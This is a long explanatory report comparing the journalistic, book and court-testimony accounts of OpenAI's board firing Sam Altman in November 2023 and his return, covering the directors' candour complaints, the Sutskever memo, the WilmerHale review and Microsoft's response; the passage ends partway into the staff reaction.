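# Books, investigations and a film about the 2023 firing and return of Sam Altman at OpenAI

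## What happened in November 2023, and what are the main accounts based on?

On Friday 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. The directors accused him of not being candid but gave no example. Employees, investors and Microsoft, the company's largest backer, pushed for his return, and late on 21 November the board agreed to take him back. Three of the four directors who had voted to remove him left the board.

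The board never published a full explanation. Most of what outsiders know comes from detailed accounts that journalists pieced together from interviews and documents. The first appeared before the crisis was over, two more were published as books in May 2025, and The New Yorker ran another long one in April 2026. Luca Guadagnino has directed a film about the episode, *Artificial*, and several of the participants have testified under oath in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

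### The board and the five days

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its stated aim was to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can reason at least as well as a person, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it created a for-profit arm to raise capital and left the nonprofit board in charge of the whole organization. Microsoft invested about $13 billion and held 49 percent of the for-profit arm, but it had no seat on the board and no vote on who ran the company. The directors could dismiss the chief executive without consulting any investor, and their duty was to serve the mission rather than to earn anyone a return.

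Six people sat on the nonprofit board in November 2023. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman; Greg Brockman, its president and the board's chairman; and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist. The other three were independent directors: Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur with a post at the policy institute RAND; and Helen Toner, a director at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. None of the independent directors held equity in OpenAI, as OpenAI (2023) noted when it announced Altman's departure.

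Earlier in the year the board had nine members. *Behind the Scenes of Sam Altman's Wild Ouster From OpenAI* (Hagey, Seetharaman and Jin, 2023) names the three who left: Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn and an investor in OpenAI; Shivon Zilis, an executive at Musk's company Neuralink; and Will Hurd, a former congressman. Within days of the firing, Metz, Mickle and Isaac reported in The New York Times that the remaining directors could not agree on replacements. With only six directors left, four votes were enough for a majority, which would have taken five on the full board.

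Sutskever and the independent directors cast those four votes. They voted on 16 November in a 15-minute video call, according to a New York Times investigation that also ran in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser as *Inside OpenAI’s crisis over the future of artificial intelligence*. That evening they told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, that she would be interim chief executive. Around noon the next day, Sutskever told Altman by video that he was fired. Altman was in Las Vegas for a Formula One race. Minutes later the four removed Brockman from the board, and he resigned from the company the same day. Microsoft had only minutes' notice of the announcement. Thrive Capital, an investment firm, had been about to lead a tender offer to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the deal went on hold.

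On 18 November Altman was back in San Francisco, supporters gathered at his house, and talks about his return began. The talks broke down on the evening of the 19th. The board named Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch, interim chief executive in Murati's place. Just before midnight Satya Nadella, who runs Microsoft, announced that he was hiring Altman and Brockman. By the end of the 20th more than 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned. Sutskever also signed it and wrote publicly that he regretted his part in the firing.

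The parties settled late on 21 November. Altman came back as chief executive but not as a director. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and two new directors joined him: Bret Taylor, a former chairman of Twitter, and Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. Microsoft was to get a nonvoting observer on the board. The accounts agree on these dates but differ on much of what happened between them.

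### Why reporters had to supply the explanation

In its announcement, the board wrote that Altman had been "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", that this had hindered the directors' work, and that they no longer had confidence in him. The announcement gave no date, subject or example. According to the Times investigation, OpenAI's outside lawyer had advised the directors to limit what they said. On the afternoon of the firing, OpenAI's executives spent about 40 minutes on a call asking for specific instances. Hagey, Seetharaman and Jin reported that the directors refused on legal grounds, then refused again a few hours later after consulting their lawyers.

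The board's further statements mostly ruled out explanations. D'Angelo told Nadella that there had been nothing nefarious. A memo to staff on the night of 19 November ruled out product safety, security, the pace of development and the company's finances as causes, and described the matter as one of governance. Because the board didn't supply an explanation, other theories spread. One, which the Columbia Journalism Review traced through the press, was that OpenAI's researchers had made a leap toward artificial general intelligence and that Altman had kept it from the board. Several sources soon cast doubt on this. A competing theory involved infighting among the directors.

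*One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced* (Robison, 2023) reported that Toner had begun to speak publicly about the decision by early December. The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to examine the firing, and in March 2024 OpenAI announced the outcome in a statement of about 800 words on its website. Altman kept his job and returned to the board. The lawyers gave oral briefings but wrote no report, and Taylor has said that the briefings made one unnecessary. The press accounts therefore remained the fullest record available to anyone outside the boardroom.

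### The accounts and their sources

The Wall Street Journal's first long reconstruction appeared while Altman was still out of his job. It is particularly valuable because it recorded both sides' accounts before either had settled on a version to defend. Hagey, Seetharaman and Jin drew on more than a dozen insiders at OpenAI and people close to the weekend's events. They quoted the board's memo to staff and messages from the company's Slack channels, and attributed the rest to people familiar with the thinking of the directors or the executives. The article contains no interview with Altman.

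Charles Duhigg's article in The New Yorker followed in early December. Duhigg had spent six months reporting on how Microsoft and OpenAI built products together when someone at Microsoft phoned him with news of the firing. He then had a week and a half to find out what had happened and rewrite the piece, he told The New Yorker (2023) in an interview. The article therefore tells the story from Microsoft's vantage point, opening in Nadella's weekly meeting with his senior leaders and following the plans that Microsoft's executives drew up on a video call. Duhigg had interviewed Murati and Sutskever before the crisis, and Altman and Toner both gave him brief comments on the record afterwards. He relied on a few unnamed people for his account of the boardroom, chiefly one "familiar with the board's discussions" and one familiar with Altman's perspective. He is a strong source on what Microsoft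 knew and did but a weaker one on why four directors voted as they did, though he gave a confident verdict on that in the interview.

The Times investigation came out on 9 December. Its reporters spoke to more than 25 people with knowledge of the events and quoted private texts and an email from Altman to his executives. An OpenAI spokesperson disputed one passage on Altman's behalf, and a lawyer for Sutskever denied another. The Journal returned to the subject on 24 December with *Sam Altman’s Knack for Dodging Bullets*, based on interviews with dozens of executives, engineers, employees, investors and friends of Altman. The article covered his whole career and discussed the firing alongside earlier complaints about his leadership. An OpenAI spokeswoman replied that the senior team had unanimously wanted him back and that the staff's support showed he was an effective chief executive.

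In March 2024 the Times published a shorter report about Murati. Its unnamed sources said she had played a key role in the ouster and described a private memo she had written to Altman. The Decoder's *OpenAI CTO Mira Murati says she was not involved* (2024) reported her denial. Two years later she told The New Yorker that the board had asked for feedback and that she stood by what she had shared. This role is narrower than the one the Times described, but it makes her a named source for part of the story that had previously relied on anonymous ones.

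The two books appeared in the same month, with opposite kinds of access. Keach Hagey, who wrote the Journal's first reconstruction with two colleagues, published an excerpt from hers in that newspaper in March 2025. According to Al-Sibai's *Trial by Fire*, the excerpt was based on dozens of interviews with insiders. The full biography, *The Optimist*, followed in May. Its publisher's page gives the number of interviews as more than two hundred, while a library catalogue gives it as more than 250 and lists Altman's family, friends, teachers and mentors among the people Hagey spoke to. Altman cooperated, but the Publishers Weekly reviewer noted that he mostly equivocated when Hagey asked whether a for-profit OpenAI had helped bring on an AI arms race.

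Karen Hao, who wrote *Empire of AI*, had covered artificial intelligence since 2018 and was one of the few journalists OpenAI had let inside in its earlier years, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI’s Secrets are Revealed in Empire of AI*. She was already working on the book when the crisis began, and Willison (2023), in *20th November 2023*, found details he had seen nowhere else in an article she co-wrote that weekend. Hao writes in her author's note that she drew on more than 300 interviews with about 260 people, over 90 of them current or former OpenAI employees, and on a large body of correspondence and documents, and that OpenAI and Altman declined to cooperate. Her account therefore relies little on the company's preferred version and includes less of Altman's own response to what others say about him.

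Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published *Sam Altman May Control Our Future—Can He Be Trusted?* in The New Yorker in April 2026. The article runs to 16,000 words, according to a podcast discussion with both reporters, Klonick, Farrow and Marantz (2026), *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz*. They interviewed more than a hundred people with first-hand knowledge of how Altman does business, and spoke with Altman more than a dozen times. They also reviewed the Sutskever memos, the documents criticising Altman and Brockman that Sutskever sent to the independent directors in autumn 2023, and more than two hundred pages connected with Dario Amodei, including notes he kept while he worked at OpenAI. Amodei left OpenAI about three years before the firing and co-founded Anthropic, a direct competitor, so his notes bear on Altman's earlier conduct and not on the events of November. Altman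 disputes many of the allegations or says that he does not remember the exchanges, and the reporters print those replies beside the claims.

| Account | Date | Evidence | Altman and OpenAI | Vantage point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hagey, Seetharaman and Jin, Wall Street Journal | November 2023 | More than a dozen insiders; board memo, Slack messages | No interview with Altman | Executives and directors in mid-crisis |
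| Duhigg, The New Yorker | December 2023 | Six months of reporting; a few unnamed sources on the board | Brief comments from Altman; earlier access to OpenAI | Microsoft |
| New York Times, in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser | December 2023 | More than 25 people; texts and an email | OpenAI spokesperson replied | Both camps, day by day |
| *Sam Altman’s Knack for Dodging Bullets*, Wall Street Journal | December 2023 | Dozens of interviews; texts | OpenAI spokeswoman replied | Altman's career |
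| New York Times, via The Decoder | March 2024 | Unnamed sources; a memo they described | Murati denied involvement | Murati's role |
| Hagey, book | May 2025 | More than 200 or more than 250 interviews | Altman gave interviews | Biography of Altman |
| Hao, book | May 2025 | More than 300 interviews; correspondence and documents | Declined to cooperate | OpenAI's staff and critics |
| Farrow and Marantz, The New Yorker | April 2026 | More than 100 people; Sutskever memos, Amodei papers | More than a dozen conversations with Altman | Altman's trustworthiness |

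The interview counts are a poor guide to how much each writer knew about the firing. Hagey's total includes Altman's schoolteachers, and Farrow and Marantz asked about two decades of business dealings. Only four people voted to fire Altman, and a small circle of executives, lawyers and confidants heard their reasons at the time. When several accounts cite someone close to the board's thinking, it may well be the same person. The accounts also aren't all independent, since Hagey's book grew out of the Journal's coverage. Agreement among them is therefore weaker confirmation than the number of publications suggests, and a document or a named witness is stronger evidence.

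All three publishers of the newspaper and magazine accounts have had dealings with OpenAI. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement on 27 December 2023, eighteen days after publishing its long investigation. Of its reports discussed here, only the one on Murati came after the suit. News Corp, which owns the Journal, signed a licensing agreement with OpenAI in May 2024, between the Journal's first articles and Hagey's excerpt. Condé Nast, which owns The New Yorker, signed an agreement that August letting OpenAI show the magazine's content in search results for a limited term. Farrow and Marantz disclosed this agreement in their article. The coverage shows no obvious commercial pattern. The New Yorker was gentler on Altman in 2023, before its owner had a contract with OpenAI, than in 2026, when the contract was in place.

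### Musk v. Altman

Musk co-founded OpenAI and gave it $38 million in its first years. He sued in March 2024 and refiled in federal court a few months later, according to SiliconANGLE's *Federal jury rules against Elon Musk in closely watched OpenAI trial* (2026). He alleged that Altman and Brockman had promised him a nonprofit and then secretly turned it into a business. Arab News' *Elon Musk loses blockbuster OpenAI suit as jury says too late* lists the defendants as the two men, the OpenAI Foundation and Microsoft. OpenAI's side answered that Musk had known of the plans all along.

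Musk's claims were about broken promises, and the firing came up in the case because those claims depended on whether Altman could be believed. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit* reported that hours of testimony dealt with Altman's integrity. Evidence that OpenAI's own directors had stopped trusting Altman was clearly useful to Musk, who also owns a rival AI company, xAI. OpenAI's lawyers called the suit a tactic to slow a competitor, a description Musk rejected, according to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*. OpenAI had strong reasons to present the firing as an inexperienced board's mistake, because a loss could have forced it back toward nonprofit status and it was preparing to sell shares to the public. The former directors also had reputations to protect. Testifying under oath makes lying riskier, but the witnesses still had these interests,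 and lawyers for each side chose which questions to ask.

The trial opened in Oakland, California, in late April 2026 and lasted three weeks. On 18 May, after two hours of deliberation, a nine-person jury found that Musk had sued too late. The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the finding and dismissed the claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) quoted her as saying that "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the finding and that she had been ready to dismiss the case on the spot. PBS's *Jury throws out Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* reported that Musk vowed to appeal. Because the claims were dismissed for being filed too late, neither the jury nor the judge decided whether Altman had misled anyone, including Musk and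 the board.

Unlike unnamed sources in a newspaper, the witnesses still testified under oath and by name. Sutskever gave a deposition (sworn testimony taken outside the courtroom) in October 2025, and the transcript became public within weeks. McCauley also gave a deposition. Toner's testimony came out during the trial, where the evidence also covered Murati's part in the ouster. Hagey and Hao had finished their books before any of this was available. Farrow and Marantz could quote from Sutskever's and McCauley's depositions, but their article appeared a few weeks before the trial began.

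## Why did the board fire Altman, according to each account?

The former directors who have testified attribute the firing to several concerns, not one decisive event. In video testimony shown to the jury in May 2026, Helen Toner said the directors described the reason as "a pattern of behavior", with "no one single cause". She connected the pattern to Altman's honesty and candour and to his resistance to oversight, Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) reported in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*. In an interview two years earlier, she had accused him of repeated dishonesty, according to Fortune (2024). Tasha McCauley similarly spoke in her deposition of "buckets of concerns", which the local news site Piedmont Exedra listed as resistance to oversight, lies, and worries that senior OpenAI leaders had expressed.

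The journalists' reconstructions mostly accept this outline but differ in emphasis. Duhigg gives the most space to Altman's attempt to remove Toner from the board. Hagey lists many incidents, some from the boardroom and some from the executive offices. Farrow and Marantz, and Hao in her book extract in The Atlantic, give more weight to safety procedures and to Sutskever's doubts about whether Altman should lead a company trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI).

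### What the directors say Altman did not tell them

The earliest of the boardroom incidents happened in the winter of 2022, a few months before OpenAI released its GPT-4 model. A joint OpenAI and Microsoft panel, the deployment safety board, reviewed models and features before release. In Hagey's version, which *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarizes, Altman told the directors that the panel had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, and Toner later learned that it had approved only one. Farrow and Marantz date the meeting to December 2022 and mention "a variety of features" without giving a number. They say Toner asked for the documentation and found that the panel had not approved two of the features: one let users fine-tune the model (train it further for a particular task), and the other deployed it as a personal assistant. The accounts are consistent if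 those two features are the unapproved ones among Hagey's three.

Farrow and Marantz write that as McCauley was leaving the meeting, an employee took her aside and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Microsoft had released an OpenAI model there without completing the required safety review, and Altman had not mentioned it during many hours of briefing the board. Farrow and Marantz call the model an early version of ChatGPT, while Hagey's article describes it as a test of the still unreleased GPT-4, according to Windows Central. Rosie Campbell, a former member of OpenAI's AGI readiness team, also said at the trial that it was a version of GPT-4. She testified that Microsoft had deployed it in India through its Bing search engine before the DSB evaluated it, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. She said the model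 posed no huge risk, but the company needed to set precedents for more powerful ones.

The main complaint against Altman in the India case is that he kept quiet about Microsoft's test. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #12*, a blog post that sides with the old board, makes the more serious charge that Altman "allowed" Microsoft to run it. Neither Farrow and Marantz nor Campbell's reported testimony supports that charge.

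The directors were also surprised to learn that Altman personally owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, a $175 million venture fund. OpenAI's investors would not see the fund's profits, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*. Altman said that he did not benefit from the fund. He also described his ownership as temporary and tax-related, according to Mowshowitz's summary of Hagey. McCauley testified more generally that the directors worried about potential conflicts of interest Altman had not disclosed. He also had not told them in advance that OpenAI would launch ChatGPT in November 2022.

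None of these episodes did visible harm, and an ordinary company's board might have let them pass. McCauley explained that this board did not because its job was to oversee the for-profit company, which it could do only if it could trust what the chief executive told it. The evidence is fairly good because the directors found much of it themselves. Toner asked for the approval records, and an employee approached McCauley directly.

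### Complaints from Murati and Sutskever

Other complaints came from inside the company. In Hagey's account, Mira Murati told the directors that Greg Brockman, who reported to her, went around her to Altman whenever they disagreed. Altman responded to her complaints by bringing the head of human resources to their one-on-one meetings, until Murati said she would not share her feedback with the board. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) quotes her describing a broader concern under oath, "about Sam saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite" to someone else.

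Sutskever had a similar grievance. Hagey reports that Altman promised both Sutskever and Jakub Pachocki, another senior researcher, that they could set the research direction, and that the resulting confusion wasted months of work. In his deposition, Sutskever said Altman had told the two of them conflicting things about how the company would be run. In his memo to the independent directors, he called this lying.

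The memo on Altman ran to 52 pages and began by accusing him of a "consistent pattern of lying, undermining his execs" and setting them against each other. One of its examples concerned Dario Amodei, who before he left OpenAI had wanted to run all of its research and have Brockman fired. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, Sutskever thought these demands were unfair but faulted Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting them. This accuses Altman more of evasiveness than of deceit, and Altman has described himself in similar terms. He told Farrow and Marantz that people criticized him because he had been "too much of a conflict avoider", particularly in his first years in business.

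Farrow and Marantz describe the Sutskever memos and Amodei's notes as an accumulation of small alleged deceptions, such as Altman offering the same job to two people. They found no single decisive piece of evidence, and a reader might dismiss any one of the incidents. Sutskever concluded that such conduct did not create the right environment for building a safe AGI. Sue Yoon, a former director, told the reporters that Altman was "not this Machiavellian villain" but could convince himself of the shifting claims in his own sales pitches, to the point of "fecklessness".

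### GPT-4 Turbo: several accounts, one origin

The memo's clearest example concerned GPT-4 Turbo, a newer version of GPT-4 that OpenAI was preparing to release in 2023. Altman had apparently told Murati that the model did not need DSB approval and had cited Jason Kwon, the company's general counsel. When she asked Kwon over Slack, he replied, "ugh . . . confused where sam got that ..."

Murati gave screenshots to Sutskever, who put them in his memo under a heading that accused Altman of lying to her about Kwon's opinion. Hagey's extract of March 2025 contained the same story, including Kwon's denial. Farrow and Marantz told it again in April 2026, working from the memo itself. A month later the jury watched Murati's recorded deposition, in which a lawyer asked whether Altman had been telling the truth about the legal department's view and she answered "No" (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells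 the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*). Peters mentions a new AI model without naming it, but the other details match the earlier accounts.

The memo, the book extract, the magazine investigation and the sworn testimony do not independently confirm one another, because they all trace back to Murati. Sutskever testified that every screenshot in that part of the memo came from her and that he had never spoken to Kwon about Turbo. He did not know whether the model had gone through the DSB, or whether Altman had wanted it to. At the time he had thought he knew, from second-hand knowledge, but "in hindsight, I realize that I didn't know it," he said. It had not occurred to him to question other people the memo named as witnesses, and he did not recall discussing it with his fellow directors.

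OpenAI's lawyer drew out these admissions, which helped the company's case. Sutskever also still had a financial interest in OpenAI and thought it was probably paying his legal fees. But he didn't retract the charge, and he said no when asked whether facts he had learned since had changed his view.

Kwon's message is the only evidence here that does not depend on Murati's word. It shows that he did not recognize the advice Altman had attributed to him, but it does not establish exactly what Altman told Murati, or whether Altman invented Kwon's opinion or misunderstood it. An OpenAI representative told Farrow and Marantz that the matter was "not a big deal", disputing the exchange's importance but not denying that it took place.

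Accounts also differ on whether the model went through safety review. Murati testified that, to be safe, she made sure it went through the DSB. Musk's lawyer Steven Molo contended in court that Altman had released Turbo without a safety review, according to Piedmont Exedra, and Mowshowitz also writes as if the model had skipped the DSB. Murati's version is preferable because she is the only one of the three with first-hand knowledge. In her version, the safety process did not fail, but Altman was dishonest if he knew that what he said was untrue.

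The same problem affects much of the case about management. Toner testified that Murati and Sutskever supplied the documentation behind the decision, according to a summary titled *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*. Most or all of Sutskever's screenshots came from Murati. The memo also claimed that Y Combinator, the startup incubator Altman once ran, had pushed him out for similar behaviour. Sutskever heard this from Murati, who was relaying a conversation with another executive, Brad Lightcap, and Sutskever did not check it with Lightcap. Altman has maintained, including in depositions, that Y Combinator never fired him. Its co-founder Paul Graham has said publicly that the partners only wanted Altman to choose between the incubator and OpenAI, but Farrow and Marantz report that Graham privately blamed the partners' mistrust for Altman's departure.

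### Toner's paper and the empty board seats

In October 2023 Toner and colleagues published a paper that seemed to criticize OpenAI for "stoking the flames of AI hype". Duhigg reports that Altman confronted her about it. She defended the paper but later apologized to the board for not anticipating how people might read it. Altman then approached other directors one at a time about replacing her. When the directors compared what he had told them, some felt he had falsely claimed to others that they supported removing her. A person familiar with the board's discussions told Duhigg that Altman would "play them off against each other" by lying about their colleagues' opinions. A person familiar with Altman's view said Altman admitted he had been "ham-fisted" in trying to get a director removed but denied trying to manipulate the board.

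According to Hagey's later account, which names the people involved, Altman told Sutskever that McCauley had said Toner should go, but McCauley had said no such thing. Mowshowitz thinks this alone justified the firing. McCauley's testimony supports the central point. TechCrunch reported that she testified Altman had misled another director about her intentions toward Toner. This incident doesn't come from Murati's screenshots, and McCauley knew firsthand what she had said.

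Sutskever testified that he remembered Toner's paper as praising Anthropic and thought publishing it was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for an OpenAI director. He had discussed her possible departure with Altman and had expressed support for it at least once. Some of the opposition to Toner was therefore real, and the allegation is specifically that Altman invented McCauley's opposition.

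Control of the board was also at stake. If Toner had left, the three directors who worked at OpenAI would have outnumbered the two remaining independent ones, and Altman, with Sutskever's support, could have decided who filled the empty seats. According to TBPN Digest's *Inside Sam Altman's firing* (2025), Hagey says the board was deadlocked for about a year over adding an AI safety expert.

Sutskever confirmed a sentence in Hagey's article saying that he had waited for a moment when the board's dynamics would allow it to replace Altman. He explained that he wanted a majority "not obviously friendly with Sam", which a run of departures from the board had produced. He had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, so the paper cannot have been his original reason.

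Al-Sibai read Hagey's extract as evidence that power struggles caused the firing, while Mowshowitz read it as a list of ordinary misconduct by a chief executive. Mowshowitz points out that the board had nine members at the start of 2023, most of them loyal to Altman, and that Altman could have filled the seats with allies as they came free. The two readings are compatible, since the directors could have wanted to fire Altman because of the complaints about him and been able to do so in November because of the vacancies.

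### Was it about AI safety?

Several early reports suggested that the firing was about AI safety. The Information wrote that it followed arguments among employees about whether OpenAI was developing AI safely enough, as quoted on the blog mjtsai (2023). At a staff meeting on the day of the firing, Sutskever defended the decision as necessary to protect OpenAI's mission, according to a New York Times report quoted by Gruber (2023). The next day, however, Lightcap told staff in a memo that the cause was a "breakdown in communication", not malfeasance or the company's safety practices, according to *Here are the latest twists in the OpenAI shakeup* (Oreskovic, 2023).

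Altman's allies offered a more hostile version of the safety explanation, blaming effective altruism. The movement aims to do as much good as possible, and many of its members regard advanced AI as a grave risk. The investor Vinod Khosla wrote that the directors' "religion of 'effective altruism'" could have set back AI's benefits, as quoted by Fortune (2023). Chris Lehane, who advised Altman during the crisis, has insisted that rogue effective altruists orchestrated a coup. OpenAI's lawyer later asked Sutskever at his deposition about Toner's past association with Open Philanthropy, a large funder linked to the movement. Sutskever had only vague knowledge of it.

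Toner's affiliations do not explain well why four directors voted to fire Altman. Sutskever had concluded on his own that Altman should go, and he testified that he had not interacted often with Toner or McCauley that year. Murati, whose material made up much of his memo, said her criticism was "completely management related". OpenAI itself had once accepted $30 million from Open Philanthropy.

AI risk also features in some accounts. Farrow and Marantz describe how Sutskever's doubts about Altman grew as Sutskever came to believe that AGI was near. Hao's extract covers concerns about both safety and candour. In the passages quoted by Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?*, she writes that Altman was "seemingly trying to circumvent safety processes for expediency" shortly before the firing. She also reports that the directors had found he "had not been forthcoming with them about a range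 of issues", including a breach of the DSB's procedures. Sutskever told three of them that he did not think Altman should have "the finger on the button for AGI". Hao concludes that the altruistic OpenAI "is gone, if it ever existed", so she sees the firing as part of a longer story about what became of the organization's founding purpose.

Duhigg's source on the board's thinking made a narrower connection, saying that nobody could ensure AI benefits humanity if they couldn't hold the chief executive accountable. This explanation fits the evidence best, because no account identifies a dangerous model or research breakthrough that the directors were trying to stop. Because they believed AI could become dangerous, the directors held the person in charge of it to a higher standard of honesty.

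### Altman's explanation and the WilmerHale review

Altman testified that the firing was an "incredible betrayal" that surprised him. According to Quartz (2026), he said the board had offered little justification beyond the claim that he had been less than forthcoming. Under questioning by Musk's lawyer, he rejected the testimony that portrayed him as dishonest and said, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson." In 2023, the person who spoke to Duhigg about Altman's perspective described "very normal and healthy boardroom debate" with directors who were unfamiliar with business norms and daunted by their responsibilities. Sutskever, who voted with those directors, partly agreed, testifying that they had rushed the process because they lacked experience in board matters.

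The departing directors had agreed to leave on the condition that their allegations be investigated, which the WilmerHale review was meant to do. In a public statement in March 2024, OpenAI acknowledged a "breakdown in trust" and cleared Altman to continue as chief executive. Farrow and Marantz report that the investigators looked mainly for clear criminality and focused much less on the questions of integrity that had led to the firing. If so, clearing him did not answer the directors' main complaint, since they had not accused him of a crime.

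Six people close to the inquiry told Farrow and Marantz that it seemed designed to limit transparency. Some said the investigators did not at first contact important figures at the company, and one employee thought the investigators wanted to acquit Altman. A person close to the inquiry said the decision not to write a report was based partly on advice from personal lawyers for Bret Taylor and Lawrence Summers, the two new directors overseeing it. Farrow and Marantz contrast this with Uber, whose board hired an outside firm that gave the public a 13-page summary.

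Taylor, who considered the oral briefings sufficient, called the review "thorough and independent". Some of the lawyers involved said it had been independent, careful and comprehensive and had "followed the facts wherever they led". Summers declined to comment on the record. Altman told Farrow and Marantz he believed that every director who joined after his return had received the briefings, but a person with direct knowledge flatly denied that they all had. Some board members said continuing doubts about the review might require a second investigation.

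## Who did what, and in what order?

WilmerHale's lawyers wrote no report, so there is no official chronology of the crisis. The published accounts agree on the main dates but not on who began building the case against Altman or why several people changed sides. Testimony and documents from Musk v. Altman answer some of these questions, but they contradict the journalists on a few points and each other on others.

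### Building the case

In Hagey's account, Sutskever cautiously made the first move. Not long after the directors learned who owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, he called Toner, which he rarely did. He didn't tell her what he thought of Altman but suggested that she speak to Murati, according to Al-Sibai's summary. He revealed that he had similar concerns only after Murati had told Toner about Altman's management. In 2023, two people familiar with the board's thinking had instead said that senior OpenAI leaders went to the directors with complaints. The difference matters most for Murati, because Hagey's version fits her later statement that the board asked for feedback and she gave it.

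Sutskever had already been considering Altman's removal for a year or more, but he testified that this was not "planning" because removal had not yet been feasible. He did not say he spent that time gathering evidence, although some reports present it that way. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he collected the screenshots after he began talking to the independent directors, at their request. He couldn't remember when that was. Farrow and Marantz describe weeks of furtive discussions, while the Times investigation, in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, describes months of them. Toner said in a 2024 interview that the directors were already talking seriously about firing Altman in late October, when he began trying to push her off the board.

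The Times also reported that in October, after Altman promoted another researcher to Sutskever's level, Sutskever told several directors that he might quit. They took this as an ultimatum to choose between the two men. Sutskever's lawyer called it "categorically false" that he had threatened to leave. If Sutskever's testimony is right, the promotion may have added to his discontent but cannot have started it.

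Asked who had requested the memo on Altman, Sutskever said it was "most likely Adam D'Angelo", though it might have been all three independent directors together. He remembered D'Angelo asking whether he had screenshots. By then Sutskever had told the three his complaints about Altman, and he thought Altman should be fired. The independent directors therefore helped assemble the case on which they later voted. Hagey reports, and Al-Sibai repeats, that the directors told Sutskever they had worried he was a spy testing their loyalty. If so, asking him for documents would have been a sensible precaution, but no witness has given that as the reason.

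Sutskever sent the memo using a form of disappearing email because he feared a leak. He testified that he kept it from Altman because, if Altman learned of the discussions with the directors, he "would just find a way to make them disappear". Farrow and Marantz also describe disappearing messages, and say that some of the images were photographed with a phone, apparently so that company devices would not record the copying. One director who received the memos told them that Sutskever "was terrified".

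According to Al-Sibai's summary of Hagey, both Sutskever and Murati sent files to the directors. In his deposition, Sutskever said he sent the memos himself, using Murati's screenshots. He thought he had probably shown her the finished memo on Altman but did not definitely remember doing so. It is unclear whether she also sent the directors anything herself.

Accounts also differ on the length of the material. Musk's lawyer Steven Molo called the memo on Altman a 52-page document, and Sutskever agreed. Farrow and Marantz describe "some seventy pages" of Slack messages and human-resources documents with explanatory text. The most likely explanation is that they also counted Sutskever's separate memo criticizing Brockman, which would account for the difference if it ran to about 18 pages. This is an inference, since neither the reporters nor the witnesses have explained the difference. Sutskever's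 lawyers have a copy of the Brockman memo, but Molo complained at the end of the deposition that they had not handed it over.

### What Microsoft knew and planned

When the directors told Murati of their decision, they got her to promise to keep quiet. Duhigg reports that they took this to mean she supported the firing or at least would not fight it. They seem to have kept the decision from Nadella so that he couldn't warn Altman.

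Accounts of when Microsoft learned of the firing differ by minutes, but in all of them it had no chance to influence the decision. Duhigg writes that an OpenAI executive phoned at around 11:30 on Friday morning to say the board would announce the firing within twenty minutes. According to the Times investigation, Murati called Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, while the directors were firing Altman. The technology news site GeekWire, which reviewed more than 200 documents from Musk's lawsuit, reports that she gave the warning 10 to 15 minutes before the directors told Altman. Scott wrote to colleagues that weekend that Murati "sounded like she had been run over by a truck".

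Duhigg then describes three plans that Microsoft's executives outlined on a video call. Plan A was to support Murati while asking the board to reconsider or explain itself. Plan B was to use Microsoft's leverage, including billions of dollars it had pledged but not yet paid, to restore Altman and replace directors. Plan C was to hire Altman and his best colleagues. He writes that the company moved to the next plan when one failed, and launched Plan C on Sunday night after the board chose Emmett Shear as interim chief executive.

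The documents show that work on Plan C started much earlier. At 7:42 on Saturday morning, Nadella texted Altman that he had "one idea", probably the job offer, since the Times investigation reported that he proposed one in a call that day. By 8:25 that evening, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had a new subsidiary ready, Microsoft RAI Inc., with papers to file as soon as the state office opened on Monday. *Behind the Scenes of Sam Altman’s Wild Ouster From OpenAI* reports that on Friday Altman and Nadella were already discussing a new Microsoft division as a fallback. Duhigg is right about when Microsoft made its offer public, but the company had been preparing it alongside efforts to reinstate Altman.

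Nadella said in his deposition that hiring OpenAI's staff "was definitely not my preferred thing", but that losing them to competitors would have been worse. He confirmed that Microsoft had estimated it would cost roughly $25 billion to match the employees' pay and unvested equity. During the crisis, a person familiar with his thinking told the Journal that he would rather see Altman back at OpenAI. The documents that GeekWire read are not a complete record of Microsoft's deliberations, because Musk's side selected them and Microsoft was a defendant in his lawsuit.

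### The staff reaction

Within hours of the firing, OpenAI's executives demanded that the directors resign that night or lose the whole team, according to the Times investigation. In Hagey's later, harsher version, as *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarizes it, Murati and the other executives gave the board 30 minutes to explain the firing or resign, and said they would otherwise quit.

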